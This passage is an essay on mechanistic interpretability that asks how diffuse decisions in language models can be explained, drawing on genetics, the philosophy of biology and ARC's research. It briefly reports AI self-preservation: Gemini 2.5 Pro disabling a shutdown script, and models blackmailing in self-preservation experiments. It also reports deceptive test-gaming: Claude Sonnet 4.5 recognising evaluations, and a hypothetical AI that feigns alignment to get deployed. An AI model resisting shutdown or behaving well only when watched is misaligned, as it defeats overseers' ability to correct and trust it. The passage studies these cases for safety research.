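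Genes and components also have different histories. Sexual reproduction reshuffles variants in every generation, so a variant spreads only if it does reasonably well in many different combinations. The components of a network are trained alongside the same partners throughout, so they can become highly dependent on one another. We might therefore expect more interactions in networks than in populations. Dropout is a partial exception because it randomly changes each unit's partners during training, which is why its inventors compared it to sexual reproduction. Natural selection also removes harmful variants before geneticists can study them, whereas ablation can disable any component, however essential.

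A network has nothing that corresponds to a gene, and this is the hardest difference to get around. DNA comes in a fixed sequence, and a variant is the same physical difference whichever trait geneticists study, even though they disagree about where some genes begin and end. When Yengo and colleagues count 12,111 variants, another team can look for the same ones. In a network, the number of contributors to an output depends on which units researchers choose, so counts can't be meaningfully compared until researchers agree on the units.

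## What can count as an explanation when no part decides

Suppose a researcher had a complete, accurate list of the 10,000 contributions that made a model write "are" instead of "is". Many people would say the researcher still didn't know why the model did so. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers' help to clarify their concepts, and "explanation" is one of the concepts that most need it. Philosophers of biology have debated similar cases for decades.

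### Localization as a research strategy

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson describe two rules of thumb that life scientists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition separates a system into components, and localization assigns tasks to those components. Most circuit studies of language models do both.

A rule of thumb can be a reasonable place to start even if it sometimes fails. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* uses Bechtel and Richardson's account to defend brain imaging against critics who think it is a mistake to look for the places in the brain that perform mental tasks. The paper accepts that many imaging studies drew conclusions from too little evidence, but denies that this discredits the whole project.

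When a decision is diffuse in the strict sense, we can decompose the margin cleanly into shares, but we can't localize the choice of "are" to any one component. If the components interact heavily, even the decomposition breaks down. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already has explanations that fit neither decomposition nor localization. They conclude that philosophers must either widen the idea of a mechanistic explanation or accept that biology has other kinds of explanation.

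### Four tests for a mere sum

Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997), sets out four conditions under which a whole is just the sum of its parts. The mass of a heap of sand meets all of them:

- *Interchange*: rearranging the grains, or swapping some for similar ones, leaves the mass the same.
- *Change of size*: adding or removing grains changes how much mass there is but nothing else about it.
- *Regrouping*: dividing the heap differently and recombining it gives the same total.
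- *No interaction*: no grain makes another heavier or lighter.

Whether a transformer's logit margin meets these conditions depends on what we count as the parts. They could be the vectors in the final residual stream, or the heads and MLP blocks that produce those vectors.

| Condition | Vectors in the final stream | Heads and MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | Holds, because the order of a sum doesn't matter | Fails between layers, because a head moved from layer 9 to layer 2 would read a different stream |
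| Change of size | Holds if the rescaling factor is fixed | Often fails: removing all three name movers cost GPT-2 small only 5% of its margin |
| Regrouping | Holds: neurons, blocks and layers give the same total | Fails between layers, because a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote |
| No interaction | Holds if the rescaling factor is fixed | Often fails: ablating 26 heads lowered the margin more than ablating all 144 |

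(Within a layer, interchange does hold for heads. They all read the same stream and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping two of them only changes their labels.)

The middle column would look the same for any transformer, even an untrained one, so it doesn't show what a model has learned. Researchers have to test the right-hand column for each decision. Wimsatt notes that the conditions can hold for one way of dividing a system and fail for another, and can hold to different degrees. In a later paper, Wimsatt warns that "we are easily fooled", because approximations can make a system look more like a sum than it is. In the earlier ablation calculation, for example, pairs whose members are useless without each other looked 97% additive.

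Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails these tests, so that it depends on how the parts are organized. Such a property may still be explained by its parts. By this definition, a strictly diffuse decision is the opposite of emergent, because it is the sum of its contributions.

### One variable that summarizes many parts

If thousands of components jointly set one variable, and the later layers use only that variable, the value of that variable can explain the output without a list of the components. For example, "the subject is plural" can explain why a model produces a plural verb.

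Since 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues have been developing causal abstraction, a way to test such explanations. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task and pairs each variable in it with some of the network's activity. Changing a variable in the small model should then have the same effect as changing the paired activity in the network.

Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two. On 3 + 4 + 2 this intermediate sum is 7, and on 1 + 1 + 5 it is 2. The experimenter copies the activity thought to represent the intermediate sum from the first run into the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 7 + 5 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the hypothesis fits the network. The copied activity can be a direction that involves every neuron in a layer, so the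 test also works when the intermediate sum is spread across many neurons.

The test is only as strict as the rules for pairing variables with activity. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the names task, even though those models cannot do the task. Researchers therefore usually restrict the pairing to simple directions, but this assumes that the model stores its variables that way.

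A useful summary variable may also not exist. The margin between the scores trivially summarizes every decision, but saying that the model wrote "are" because "are" had the higher score doesn't explain why it scored higher. Where a useful variable does exist, it explains only what happens after the model has set it.

### A sum that predicts without explaining

When researchers can't find a summary variable, they can still predict the outcome by adding up the estimated effects of many parts. COAR does this with the components of a network, and polygenic scores do it with the genetic variants associated with a trait. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer has long argued that such predictions can be accurate without explaining much.

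Turkheimer (2016) distinguishes weak from strong genetic explanation. A weak explanation establishes only that genetic differences between people are correlated with differences in a trait. Such correlations exist for nearly everything, including divorce. A strong explanation identifies a specific genetic mechanism, such as the mutation that causes both the dementia and the involuntary movements of Huntington's disease.

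Turkheimer illustrates weak explanation with a database of American cities in which cities with similar demographics also have similar crime rates. Saying that crime shows "demographic influence" would only mean that demographics are related to crime in some way nobody understands. Similarly, genes may be a poor level at which to study divorce, even if a large enough study will always find correlations between the two.

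Turkheimer also found that genetic analyses of personality tend to reproduce what psychologists already knew. Traits that go together in people also go together in the genetic data, so the data do little to explain why. One could check attribution scores for the same problem by comparing the components that score highly for flattery with those that score highly for agreeing with the user. If the two sets overlap only as much as one would expect from how often the behaviours occur together, the scores add nothing to what a study of the outputs would show.

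*The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes a similar point with a Martian anthropologist who notices that big houses, sports cars and designer clothes go together and calls this pattern "wealth". The Martian predicts wealth accurately from people's jobs and education, but doesn't know that it means having a lot of money. The essay is otherwise optimistic about explanations that add up many small causes. It argues that genetics began to make progress when researchers stopped looking for shortcuts and measured everything, and suggests that researchers in other slow-moving sciences may also face far more causes than they expect.

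Some of Turkheimer's criticism doesn't apply to networks, because ablation scores come from experiments and so measure effects, not just correlations. Turkheimer also doesn't require a strong explanation to be short. A countable network of genes would qualify if scientists could trace the genes' effects through the brain to behaviour. By the same standard, a thousand components could explain a decision if researchers knew what each one responded to and how it affected the next, but ablation scores alone would not be enough.

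### How training produced the behaviour

Biologists explain many traits by the natural selection that produced them. Researchers can likewise explain a model's behaviour by its training, no matter how many components produce that behaviour.

Such an explanation can be very short. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reconstruct the network. But using this description to explain a particular move would require repeating the training and then studying the resulting network.

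Training history also can't show which of several equally rewarded motives a model has learned. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, describes an AI that wants to be deployed as widely as possible and therefore does whatever makes it look aligned in tests. Training would reinforce this behaviour just as it would genuinely good conduct. Knowing what a developer rewarded therefore narrows down what a model may have learned, but can leave more than one possibility.

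*A Mike's-Eye View* proposes recording new structure as training adds it to the weights, partly as a precaution. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, in a reasonable time, nobody could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

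ARC's main idea is to explain a network's behaviour statistically, without relying on a person to understand it. The researcher first estimates the behaviour by assuming that different parts of the computation are independent, then revises the estimate when an argument shows that they aren't.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one in a million inputs. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this chance only by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

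Another calculation shows why the independence assumption matters so much for diffuse decisions. Suppose 1,000 components each add or subtract 0.1 with equal probability, and the model does something harmful only when the total is above 10. If the components are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 3.2 and exceeds 10 about once in 1,300 runs. If each pair of components instead has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 10.5, and the total exceeds 10 in about one run in six, assuming it still roughly follows a bell curve. Such a small correlation would be very hard to detect in any one pair, but it makes the harmful behaviour about 200 times as common. A good explanation would have to include these correlations and, ideally, their source.

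ARC wants a method that estimates a model's average output at least as well as running the model on random inputs, a goal it calls the *matching sampling principle*. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The principle states that, for any network, some explanation of its structure would let an estimator do at least this well in about the same computing time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. The estimator also has to do well on a question chosen at random from many, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

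The estimator also must not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and an initial estimated average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that a researcher tries. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1, but an estimator of ARC's kind would put it at 100/2ⁿ until someone supplied a structural reason to expect the same result on the other inputs. This rule is meant for models that might behave well only on the inputs people are likely to test.

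Wu, Lecomte and colleagues did this for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Layer by layer, their method calculates the average activity of the neurons, how they vary together and, for greater accuracy, more complicated statistics called cumulants. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

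A random network is about as diffuse as a network can be, because it has had no training to give any neuron a special role. The result therefore shows that one can calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights without identifying which parts are important.

Trained networks are much harder. AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and the contest is limited to random networks. In *Low probability estimation*, an earlier study of small transformers, methods that used the model's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than the best methods that used only its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to improve an estimate.

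ARC is betting that good explanations of network behaviour exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the network. *Returning to ARC* calls the first claim "very likely to be true" and gives the second a less than even chance. Overall, the executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

Even if ARC succeeds, its explanations may be as long and unreadable as the network. A computer could use them to work out how often a model does something, but they wouldn't help a person understand why it did so on one occasion.

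### No account much shorter than the model

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that a useful short explanation is possible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with roughly a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, we probably wouldn't need such a large model. A summary would also lose the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

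This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against a short explanation of one choice. About 200 neurons are enough to reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject in one sentence template, though they could not replace the whole model. An exact description can also be much longer than a useful one. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that a random string has no description shorter than itself, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it.

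Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that AI models, like the weather, are complex systems with properties that appear only when many parts act together. That may be true of many behaviours, but the parts of a strictly diffuse decision combine in the simplest possible way. The decision is hard to explain because it has so many parts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Neither this assumption nor its opposite has to hold for all behaviours. Subject–verb agreement fits their assumption better, and a choice between two near-synonyms might fit the opposite one.

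### What each kind of explanation is good for

| Explanation | Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Editing behaviour | Detecting a dangerous intention | Assigning responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary variable | Good if later layers rely on the variable | Good | Good if the intention has its own variable | Can show which step went wrong |
| Sum of contributions | Limited, because scores may differ between inputs | Good, with some side effects | Poor | Divides credit among components |
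| Training history | Rough expectations | Suggests how to retrain | Suggests what to look for | Identifies the developer's choices |
| Statistical argument | Averages and rare events, so far in very simple networks | By training against the estimate, so far in simple cases | ARC's goal, not yet achieved | Could show that a failure was foreseeable |
| No short account | Run the model | Trial and error | Testing and monitoring | Depends on who trained and deployed the model |

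Diffuse contributions can make some predictions easier. Suppose a margin of 3.0 is the sum of 1,000 contributions of 0.003, and each estimate is wrong by 50% in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is wrong by only about 0.05. If all the estimates were 50% too high, the total would be wrong by 1.5. But such a sum describes only one input, so COAR's scores for one image, for example, don't predict what the network would do with another.

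Editing also remains possible when no single part decides, as statins and the sycophancy vector show. Precise edits are harder, because a component that contributes slightly to one decision usually contributes to many others.

A summary variable can help detect hidden misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They didn't need to know how many components produced the recognition.

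Detection is much harder if a dangerous intention has no such vector. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that deception depends on how components interact, so checking neurons one at a time would never find it. A statistical explanation could miss it too. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the problem that a hidden intention may make no difference to a model's performance in training. The search for an explanation would have to include this one irrelevant-looking fact while leaving out countless others. (A later comment from someone at ARC says that it had much clearer answers to most such questions by 2026.)

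A sustained plan may be easier to find than a diffuse choice of word, because a model that pursues the same hidden aim over many steps has to keep track of it, either in its text or in activity that later steps can use. This makes a summary variable more likely, but researchers might not recognize it.

Diffuse decisions cause the most trouble for explanations meant to identify a responsible component. When such a decision is lopsided, every component's degree of responsibility is close to zero. Political philosophers call a similar difficulty in large organizations the "problem of many hands". In practice, people usually want to know whether a developer or user should have prevented a harm. That depends on what the developer or user knew and tested, which can be established without identifying a responsible neuron.

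If decisions are diffuse, people can still predict averages, edit behaviour and hold developers to account. But they cannot rule out a dangerous intention by inspecting a few important parts, because the others might jointly produce it.

### The dispute over research strategy

These limits matter for a disagreement about what interpretability researchers should work on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: separate the network into components, describe what each one does, and test the descriptions. The first two steps are close to Bechtel and Richardson's pair of strategies, and the third adds a check. Sharkey and colleagues treat the first step as unsolved, since neurons and attention heads often seem to be the wrong units. On this view, some apparently diffuse decisions may become localized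 once researchers find better units.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks and points to increasingly simple and faithful circuits, including those in weight-sparse models. It argues that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is actually happening.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have given up full reverse engineering as their main goal. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for a long time measured progress by how well these reconstructed the network's activity. They now think this taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false. They still consider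 autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

They now recommend choosing a task that tests progress towards a safety goal and trying the simplest methods first. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its mathematics problems. The researchers explained this behaviour without examining any of the model's components. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

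One commenter on the post objected that researchers who always ask how their work will be useful are less likely to make fundamental discoveries, since nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's in advance. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. Yogesh objects instead, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, that improving a score on a task is not the same as understanding the model.

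Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders to spend less on mechanistic interpretability because of its record. They list methods that once looked promising, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. One such method gave almost the same maps after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. They also cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which months of work produced an explanation that held up less well when the question format changed slightly. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons.

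*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that analysing networks has repeatedly led to better ones. It says the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) led to better designs for another type of language model, and that causal abstraction improved steering. The Sonnet 4.5 case, made public after Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, also counts against their statement that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", but it supports their preference for patterns across many neurons. Nanda and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

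The critics and the pragmatists therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since both are willing to use a summary variable without tracing the components behind it. This makes their methods less vulnerable to diffuse decisions than full reverse engineering is, but more likely to produce a convenient but wrong explanation. Reading the chain of thought worked for Gemini, but in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, removing the sentences about self-preservation hardly changed what the models did.
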